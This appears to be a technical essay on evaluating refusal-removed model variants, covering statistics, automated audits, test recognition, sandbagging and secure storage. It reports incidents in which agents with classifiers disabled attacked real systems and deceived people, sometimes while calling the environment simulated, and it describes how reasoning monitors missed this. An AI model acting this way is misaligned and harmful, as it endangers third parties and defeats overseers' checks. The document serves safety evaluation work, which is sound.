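Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes about 770 samples per model (7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004, plus a small correction). A rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300, and a rise from 1% to 5% takes about 280.

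These figures assume independent samples. Answers to one question asked 300 times are not independent, because they all depend on how likely that question is to draw a bad answer. One GPT-4o copy that Wang and colleagues had trained on benign Python functions gave misaligned answers 2% of the time overall, but 28% when a user asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn. If all 44 questions counted equally, that one question accounted for about a third of the total. The model would have looked considerably better on a test set without it.

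Statisticians describe this with a correlation *ρ* between answers to the same prompt. If each prompt gets *m* answers, *n* answers in total are worth only about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Take 44 prompts with 20 answers each, 880 in all, and suppose *ρ* is 0.3. The divisor is 6.7, so the test is worth about 131 independent samples. A clean run would then give an upper bound of about 2.3%, not the 0.3% that 880 independent samples would give. Repeated answers are still fine for learning how the variant behaves on those particular 44 questions. They say much less about the questions that nobody wrote down, so new prompts are a better use of money than further answers to old ones.

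A simple way to account for both the pairing and the repetition is to compute one difference per prompt and use the spread of those differences. With 400 prompts, an average rise of 2 points and a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 15 / √400 = 0.75 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points. When bad answers are very rare, repeatedly resampling whole prompts from the results gives a more reliable interval than this formula.

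Grading mistakes further increase the number of samples needed. If a judge catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, true rates of 1% and 3% appear as about 1.8% and 3.4%. The gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.6, and the evaluator needs about 1,600 samples per model instead of the 770 needed with a perfect judge.

### Why low KL divergence is not a pass

Comparing output probabilities seems to take less work than collecting and grading thousands of answers. If the KL divergence between the original model and the variant is close to zero on ordinary prompts, the two seem to be nearly the same.

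Now imagine a variant that copies the original 97% of the time but gives a malicious answer the other 3%, on every prompt. The original never gives such answers. Each good answer has 0.97 times its old probability, so the divergence of the variant from the original, measured on the original's answers, is

log (1 / 0.97) ≈ 0.03

for a whole answer. Spread over 300 tokens, that is about 0.0001 per token. Harmless changes in phrasing could easily produce more. If the variant misbehaved on only one prompt in a thousand, the average would be a thousand times smaller again, and if nobody included that kind of prompt, the misbehaviour would contribute nothing at all.

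Measuring the divergence on the variant's answers is more sensitive. If the original would give such malicious answers once in a million tries, the divergence for the same variant rises to about 0.28 per answer. But the evaluator has to estimate it by sampling answers from the variant, and will notice the difference only once the sample includes some malicious ones, which the evaluator could have spotted by reading the answers.

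Pinsker's inequality implies that, on a given prompt, two models' chances of showing a particular behaviour differ by at most √(*D*/2), where *D* is the divergence for the whole answer. A *D* of 0.02 still allows a difference of 10 percentage points. An average divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over 200 tokens, which raises the limit to 100 percentage points and so rules out no difference at all.

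A high divergence doesn't prove misalignment either, since a change of tone can cause one. The measure is useful as a quick check for a badly damaged variant before the evaluator spends money on sampling.

### What automated audits add, and what their judges miss

Writing and grading long agentic tests by hand is slow. Petri, an open-source tool, uses other models to automate much of this work. As Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) explains, a researcher writes a short brief called a seed instruction, and an auditor model turns it into a scenario. The auditor plays the user and simulates the results of any tools the model under test tries to use. If an approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge model then picks out key passages and scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 default dimensions, such as deceiving the user or self-preservation. According to Meridian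 Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, Petri comes with over 170 seed instructions. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI developer.

Several of the default dimensions measure cooperation with misuse or with a harmful system prompt, and they feed into a summary score called "concerning". A variant that complies as intended will therefore score worse on the summary even if nothing else has changed. The dimensions for unprompted behaviour, such as unprompted deception of the user, are more informative. An evaluator could also keep a dimension for compliance so that the judge can record it separately. Anthropic noticed that judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned against the explicit wording of the rubric, and that adding dimensions sometimes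 helped.

Judges make other mistakes:

- They may miss subtle misalignment and flag benign conduct. When Anthropic had the same judge score transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85.
- GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did, and o4-mini gave mostly 1s and 10s and underrated concerning transcripts.
- Ahlqvist and colleagues used two newer judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On whether Opus 4.8 had put a user's wishes above its system prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 17 transcripts a score of 5 or more, while Opus 5 never went above 4.
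- Some judges refuse to score a transcript at all. This could bias a paired test if it happens more with the variant's transcripts. When a judge refused, Ahlqvist and colleagues dropped that scenario from every condition they were comparing, which keeps the comparison fair but may remove the worst cases.

Judges should score one dimension at a time. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts by hand for signs that the model had recognised a test, and a judge that scored one dimension per call agreed with their labels better than one that scored all dimensions together. They did not check their judges' misbehaviour scores against human labels in the same way. An evaluator should have people read every transcript that a judge flags and a random sample of the rest, because the flagged ones alone can't show how much the judge missed.

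Petri's flexibility also makes pairing harder. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the auditor improvises its environment differently on every run, so two runs from one seed may not be comparable. The auditor also reacts to the target's replies, so a variant that answers differently early on may soon face a different test. One solution is to record the opening of an audit and give it to all three models, letting them diverge only at the decision that matters. The opening can also come from real use, as in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), where an auditor continues public, benign coding sessions for several turns.

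Petri's absolute scores mean little because they depend on the choice of seeds. This is less of a problem here, since a paired test uses only the differences between scores.

### When the model recognises the test

These checks assume that models behave in the test as they would outside it, but recent models can often tell the two apart. Ahlqvist and colleagues showed each target model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit about half the time. With ordinary Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 10% of the time, Opus 4.8 chose it 2% of the time, and GPT-5.5 chose it 1% of the time.

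Even a well-paired comparison can mislead, because the intervention may change how often the model recognises a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If the original recognises 60% of the tests, it will misbehave on 2% of them overall. A variant with the same misbehaviour rates in each case that recognises only 20% will misbehave on 4%, and will seem twice as misaligned. Refusal ablation may well change how often a model recognises tests, since it changes what models report about their own states.

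The evaluator should therefore record signs of test recognition in all three models. Counting how often a model voices suspicion gives a lower bound on recognition, since it may be suspicious without saying so. Asking it to sort transcripts, as Ahlqvist and colleagues did, probably comes closer to an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise be looking for one. They call measuring recognition an unsolved problem.

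Making the tests more realistic somewhat reduces how often models recognize them as tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes clues in the task, such as a model having unusual authority, from clues in the surroundings, such as an implausible user. The test often depends on the first kind, so Anthropic mainly tried to remove the second. Rewriting the seeds and filtering out unrealistic actions together cut the recognition rate by a median of 47.3% in Claude models.

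Real materials can also make an audit more convincing. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The share of audits that looked more realistic than real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, with no significant change in how often the models cheated. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the target model criticise the auditor's planned actions, which raised that share from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8.

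More realism can change what a test measures. Anthropic found that some models missed opportunities for misbehaviour when these were less conspicuous. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' more realistic audits, the harmful element tended to arrive gradually, as part of routine work. Sonnet 4.6 clearly went along with a bad request or a mistaken user in 19 transcripts, up from 4 in the blunter audits. GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps in the blunter audits, such as alerting a regulator on its own initiative, but did so less in the realistic ones. Which model looks worse therefore depends on the style of audit, so the test set should include both styles. If the target helps to write its own audits, the original and the variant will also face different tests. Using the original as the critic for all three models would avoid this.

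### Looking inside the model

Internal checks can sometimes give a warning before any bad answer appears. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into separate features (2.1 million in this case), to find the activation patterns that they linked to misalignment. The most influential feature, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to text by morally dubious characters. They measured how much fine-tuning had raised its average activity on the 44 test questions.

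The feature's activity rose substantially when as little as 5% of the training data was insecure code or bad health advice, even though the rate of misaligned answers was still 0%. It also rose in the GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, which gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. An evaluator who relied only on sampled answers would have missed both increases.

The feature perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models among those trained on good or bad advice and code. However, the researchers had picked the feature partly because it was active in those same misaligned models, so the result doesn't establish an error rate for new ones. The feature was only weakly active in models fine-tuned on human-written data, even though some of them gave many misaligned answers. Those models were often incoherent, though, and the researchers think their misalignment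 had a different cause. Persona jailbreaks also activate the feature strongly, so a high reading under such a prompt may reflect only the prompt.

Wang and colleagues' method can also be used to check data before training a model on it. They artificially strengthened the feature in the original GPT-4o and checked whether this made the answers in a dataset more probable. Strengthening the feature had this effect for all the bad-advice datasets and mostly not for the good ones. An evaluator could try this on harmful-compliance data, though the researchers tested only advice and code.

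Few outside evaluators have a sparse autoencoder for the model they are testing. Minder and colleagues describe a simpler check that needs only the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. They ran both models on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averaged the difference between their activations over the first few tokens. They identified words associated with this difference, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what the training had taught. This made a model trained on risky financial advice recommend high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

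GPT-5 used these clues and up to five questions to the models to identify the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the 33 fine-tuned models. Without the clues, it identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. Six of the 33 models were emergently misaligned, and the clues alone reliably revealed bad training data or strange behaviour in three of them.

That is a 50% miss rate for the kind of problem that matters here. The 91% also doesn't measure false alarms, because all 33 models had a narrow purpose to find. Evaluators can get some idea of the false-alarm rate by also giving the investigator their benign control, without saying which model is which.

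The traces fade when the training data is varied. Adding one piece of unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened them considerably, and the investigator generally failed when the amounts were equal. A recipe like Halloran's, with 98% of its data taken from books, might leave little to find. In a harmful-compliance variant, the check will also pick up the hazardous subject itself, which is expected. The worrying signs would be unrelated to that subject, such as a tendency to deceive users. The check is less useful for the other interventions. With refusal ablation, much of the difference will be the direction that the evaluator removed on purpose, and prefills and jailbreaks leave no trace in the weights.

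### Deciding in advance

With so many measures, an evaluator who looks at the results first can find a reason to accept or reject almost any variant. Even when a variant is no worse than its original, testing all 36 Petri dimensions at the 5% level would have an 84% chance of producing at least one false alarm if the dimensions were independent. Many of them overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still uncomfortably high. It is better to choose a few main measures beforehand and treat the rest as leads to follow up.

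The rule also needs a margin, meaning the largest rise in bad answers that the evaluator is willing to accept. A result that is "not statistically significant" is no substitute, because a small enough test will find nothing significant in any variant. Suppose the margin is 2 points, each model answers 1,000 different prompts, and the original gives 10 bad answers. The 95% limits below apply to each side separately and ignore the pairing, which would usually narrow them:

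| Bad answers from the variant | Rise | Lower limit | Upper limit | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 0.4 points | −0.4 | 1.2 | Accept |
| 25 | 1.5 points | 0.5 | 2.5 | Undecided |
| 45 | 3.5 points | 2.3 | 4.7 | Reject |

The evaluator accepts the variant if the upper limit is below the margin and rejects it if the lower limit is above the margin. The evaluator should apply this rule separately to each main measure and to the plain and training-like formats. Averaging the results could hide that a variant behaves well in chat but is dishonest in the format of the capability test.

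Some findings shouldn't be averaged with other results. A single case is enough to stop and investigate if a person reading the transcripts confirms that the variant sabotaged a task or deliberately hid what it was doing, and the original does nothing similar on the same prompt. A warning from an internal check is weaker evidence, given the error rates, and should lead to more sampling in the suspicious area instead of an automatic rejection.

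Evaluators also need a plan for undecided results, because an evaluator who keeps adding prompts until the upper limit drops below 2 points will eventually accept some variants that should be rejected. The rule could allow one extension of, say, another 2,000 prompts, with stricter limits to account for testing twice, and reject the variant if the result is still unclear.

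## When does a misaligned variant spoil the test, and which method suits which test?

An evaluator might reasonably not care whether a variant is misaligned. Suppose the variant answers 500 multiple-choice questions on a computer with no network connection, and a script grades the answers. The variant has no user to mislead, and the script marks a lie as a wrong answer. Misalignment also can't supply knowledge, so a dishonest model that passes a virology exam still knows virology. Attackers will probably remove refusals crudely, so a misaligned variant may resemble the models they use more closely than a well-behaved one would.

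Occasional bad answers would also lower the score only slightly. OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 7% of the time. If a variant could correctly answer 80% of an exam's questions but gave bad answers to 7% of those, it would score about 74%. The drop would matter only if the threshold lay between 74% and 80%.

This argument works for a high score on a test with an answer key, but not for a low score, for long answers that a grader has to judge by impression, or for a model that can act through tools. In those cases, misalignment can make the evaluator underestimate the model's ability, cause harm during the test, or lead the evaluator to blame the deployed model for something only the variant would do.

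### Underestimating ability

A sandbagging model would spoil its answers strategically. If it guessed that the threshold was 80%, it could get just enough questions wrong to score 78%.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that anti-refusal training aimed only at explicit refusals could generalise to hidden underperformance. One likely route is that the training penalises "I can't help with that" but not a vague or incorrect answer, so a model still inclined to refuse can avoid the penalty by answering badly. This is a hypothesis, and it applies to helpful-only training as much as to training on a small set of harmful-compliance answers. Trainers can reduce the risk by rewarding good answers and not just the absence of a refusal. Ablation, prefilling and jailbreak prompts involve no training, so they can't teach a model to underperform, but they may not stop a model that already does.

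*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a variation on the previous section's sandbagging test. It adds a note describing harmless questions as a dangerous capability test, and counts only questions that the same model answered correctly without the note. A system prompt told the model to underperform on such tests, so the results don't show how often a model would do so on its own. An evaluator who borrows the design should ask the questions twice without the note. A model that gets each question right 90% of the time will, by chance, miss about 10% of the questions it got right before, so only a larger drop suggests sandbagging.

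A misaligned variant can more easily spoil a test that has no answer key, because a faked answer can pass for a real one or look like ignorance. Including some tasks whose answers the evaluator can check, for example by running code in isolation, helps show how far to trust the grades on the rest.

### Harm during the test

A variant with tools can do damage even when its test score is accurate. Small risks add up over a long task. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of departing from its instructions at each step, it would do so at least once in about 63% of 1,000-step runs.

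The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had such a failure without using a variant. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious actions were attempts to deceive people and to get malicious code into public software. These attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

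AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It reports no change to the models' own refusal training and calls them "models with alignment training". They were therefore the original models with an outside filter removed. A variant that passed every comparison with its original could have behaved just as badly, because those comparisons only test whether the intervention made the model worse.

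Several features of the test made the behaviour more likely. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour.

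Clearer instructions do not always prevent out-of-scope attacks. AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, again with the cyber classifiers off. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

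Telling a model that it has no internet access is no substitute for disconnecting it. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. In all four, the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Testers can guard against this by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment before starting the model and after any change to the setup.

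Evaluators should also monitor what the model does and what leaves the network, whatever reasons the model gives. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff contained it within about an hour. When Anthropic tried new monitors on its own incidents, one that read the models' reasoning would have missed the worst case, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the incidents.

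AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute resumed most testing that autumn, after tightening internet controls, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs its tests. It also says the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A multiple-choice exam with no tools meets that standard fairly easily. Making an agentic test meet it takes much more work, and removing refusals more narrowly doesn't reduce that work by much.

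### Blaming the deployed model for the variant's conduct

Results about ability carry over from a variant to the original model much better than results about behavior do. If a variant solves a hazardous problem, the original probably had most of the ability already, unless the intervention taught it. But the intervention may have created any deception the variant shows.

Even two ordinary models with similar ability can behave very differently. *VirtualCrime* (2026) had models carry out simulated crimes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided failure on 85.2% and 84.2% of their turns, but their rates of excess harm were 18.3% and 5.0%, a difference that a capability score would not show.

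Anthropic's investigation of the AISI incident suggests a way to tell whether misbehavior comes from the original model or from the intervention. Anthropic restarted models from a particular point in the record of a Mythos 5 run. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. An evaluator whose variant misbehaves could cut the transcript just before the bad decision and let the original continue from there. If the original does the same thing about as often, the intervention is probably not to blame. The evaluator should also run the original from the beginning some of the time, because the variant's words in the earlier transcript could influence it much as a prefill does.

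The original model's conduct can still make the product customers use look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic says the cyber classifiers on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Testers should report which filters were off and whether the misconduct came from the original model, the variant or both.

Calling the test a simulation does not excuse a model's misconduct. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. After rerunning the incidents with altered evidence, it concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that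 attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

### Matching the method to the test

In the first three cases below, the evaluator works for the developer or has the weights. An outside evaluator who can only query the model through an interface has fewer options.

| Case | First choice | Cross-check | Main remaining uncertainty |
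| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual knowledge test | Refusal ablation while the model runs | Prefilling the original | Whether the model answers wrongly on purpose |
| Study of human uplift | A well-tested helpful-only model | An ablated model answering the participants' questions | How far bad advice held participants back |
| Long agentic cyber task | The original with outside classifiers off | Refusal ablation while the model runs | Performance against active defenders or with human help |
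| Only an interface | Several simple jailbreak prompts | Prefilling or a fine-tuning service, where available | What the remaining refusals hide |

**Factual knowledge.** In the open models tested, ablation usually removes more refusals than fine-tuning does and rarely lowers exam scores by much. Moderate misalignment is also fairly harmless here because answers are scored against a key. Prefilling is a good cross-check because it tends to fail differently. Ablation may disturb the model's knowledge, while a prefilled model keeps its weights but may still refuse. On hard science problems, the prefill should leave the model room to reason before it answers. If both methods give about the same low score, damage from ablation is probably not the cause, but sandbagging could be, since a model could sandbag under either method.

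**Human uplift.** In an uplift study, evaluators give the model to some participants but not others and compare how many in each group succeed. Participants may ask hundreds of questions over several days. Jailbreaking each request would add work unrelated to the task, and prefilling every reply would be impractical. The variant also has to advise people honestly, so a helpful-only model that has passed tests of honesty and calibration is the best choice. Ablation is riskier here because it can make a model more optimistic.

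Bad advice from the variant can shrink a real effect so much that the study is too small to detect it. Suppose 20% of people succeed without the model and 35% would succeed with a well-calibrated version. By the sample-size formula from the previous section, the study needs about 135 people in each group. If the variant's mistakes lower the 35% to 30%, the study needs about 290 in each group, and one with only 135 in each could easily miss the effect.

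Adding a third group for an ablated model would be expensive. The evaluator can instead send a sample of the participants' questions to the ablated model and have experts compare both sets of answers without knowing which model wrote them. This would show whether one variant gives worse advice, but not how people would have acted on it. To protect participants, the study should also keep a self-harm filter on if it doesn't interfere with the task, because OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to people asking for ordinary advice.

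For long cyber tasks, the original model is a sensible starting point because models often refuse agentic tasks less than direct questions, and some refuse no cybersecurity tasks. Prefilling would require the evaluator to intervene at every turn, and jailbreak prompts have substantially reduced performance on long tasks.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes tests on AISI's *Zero Energy* range, a simulated company network with modern defences. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, took control of the target systems in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A cross-check with an ablated version is most useful for a model that fails. If the ablated version succeeded, the original's failure would have come from unwillingness.

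Extra runs are fairly cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so ten more would cost about $1,700. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. But more runs or a second variant can't fix flaws in the range. Zero Energy had no security team responding to the attack, and a router error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Both flaws could make the models look more capable than they would be against a real company. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and says a person steering the agent could improve the results.

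When evaluators have only an interface to the model, jailbreak prompts are usually the only method available to all of them. The evaluator should try several prompts that use neither elaborate codes nor malicious roles, and estimate how much they reduce the quality of answers to harmless questions. If the service allows prefilling or fine-tuning, the evaluator can use either to cross-check the results. Otherwise, the evaluator could ask the developer to run the same questions on a helpful-only model and report the score without sharing the model.

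*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, defines them as how much a model can help an adversary who can only send it inputs and read its outputs, which suits this case. The definition excludes long-running agents and the harm people go on to cause. A low score on this basis may be some evidence of what a customer can get today, but it can't show that the weights would be safe to publish.

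### Is a careful helpful-only model safer than a crude edit?

A small change to the weights can have wide effects on behaviour, so a smaller intervention is not necessarily safer, and nobody has trained the resulting model to cope with those effects. A developer making a helpful-only model can train it to be honest and stay within its instructions while it learns to comply, then test it and correct its faults. A developer who ablates a direction and finds that the model's moral judgment has worsened may have little choice but to look for another direction.

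This is a good reason to prefer a well-trained helpful-only model to a crude edit, but it doesn't show that existing helpful-only models are well trained. The label describes what a model complies with, and is little evidence of how much effort went into preserving its honesty. OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o also got worse after further training on ordinary human-written data, so correcting faults with more training may not be easy.

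A fair experiment would start from one original model and produce three variants:

- a helpful-only model trained with extra examples of honesty and restraint
- a helpful-only model trained without those examples
- a carefully ablated model.

The researchers would compare them with the original on the same tests of broader alignment, with compliance rates as closely matched as possible. They would also need a planted ability, such as a password-locked skill, to check whether any variant failed to show what it could do. If, across several model families, the first variant stayed close to the original and the ablated one didn't, the case for helpful-only training would be much stronger. The opposite result would favour ablation. If the examples of honesty made most of the difference, developers could try training an ablated copy on them too.

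None of the studies described so far makes this comparison. Until someone does, an evaluator with a choice should pick the variant that does better in its own tests, even if it is less narrow.

### Storing and deleting variants

Prefills, jailbreak prompts and run-time ablation leave no altered model behind. Helpful-only models, fine-tuned copies and permanently ablated copies remain dangerous after the test because anyone who obtains one gets a model that rarely or never refuses.

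How much this adds to the risk depends on whether the original model's weights are public. If they are, a stolen ablated copy helps an attacker little, because they could have made one themselves. A copy trained in hazardous skills would help them more. If the weights are secret, the main danger is that every extra copy gives thieves another chance to steal the model.

Evaluators often don't need to store a whole copy of the edited model. A refusal direction with 4,096 entries takes up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per entry, while a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes. An evaluator can keep the direction, delete the edited model and rebuild it later. Some fine-tuning methods also put the whole change into a small file of added weights, which is of little use without the original model. That file should be kept in a separate encrypted store with its own access controls.

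Only named people should be able to run a variant, and the system should log each use. Giving the variant a distinctive name makes it less likely that someone will connect it to a public service by mistake. The variant also shouldn't write training data for other models or grade their answers, because its faults could spread beyond the test. Developers that share variants with outside testers can set similar rules for them. Anthropic, for example, has set requirements for partners that run pre-release models without cyber safeguards, which they must meet before they start.

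Evaluators should set a deletion date in advance, but it should fall some time after the test ends. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for incidents and missed one from January 2026, which it found only in August. AISI and Anthropic also had to run Mythos 5 again to work out why it had behaved as it did, which they could not have done if the model had been deleted. It makes sense to keep the variant, or everything needed to rebuild it exactly, until someone has reviewed the transcripts and investigated anything serious.

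Deletion should then cover intermediate training copies, backups, and any copies on rented machines or held by a fine-tuning service. The transcripts should stay, because later investigators may need them. Since the transcripts may contain the hazardous answers in plain text, they need access controls as strict as those on the variant.
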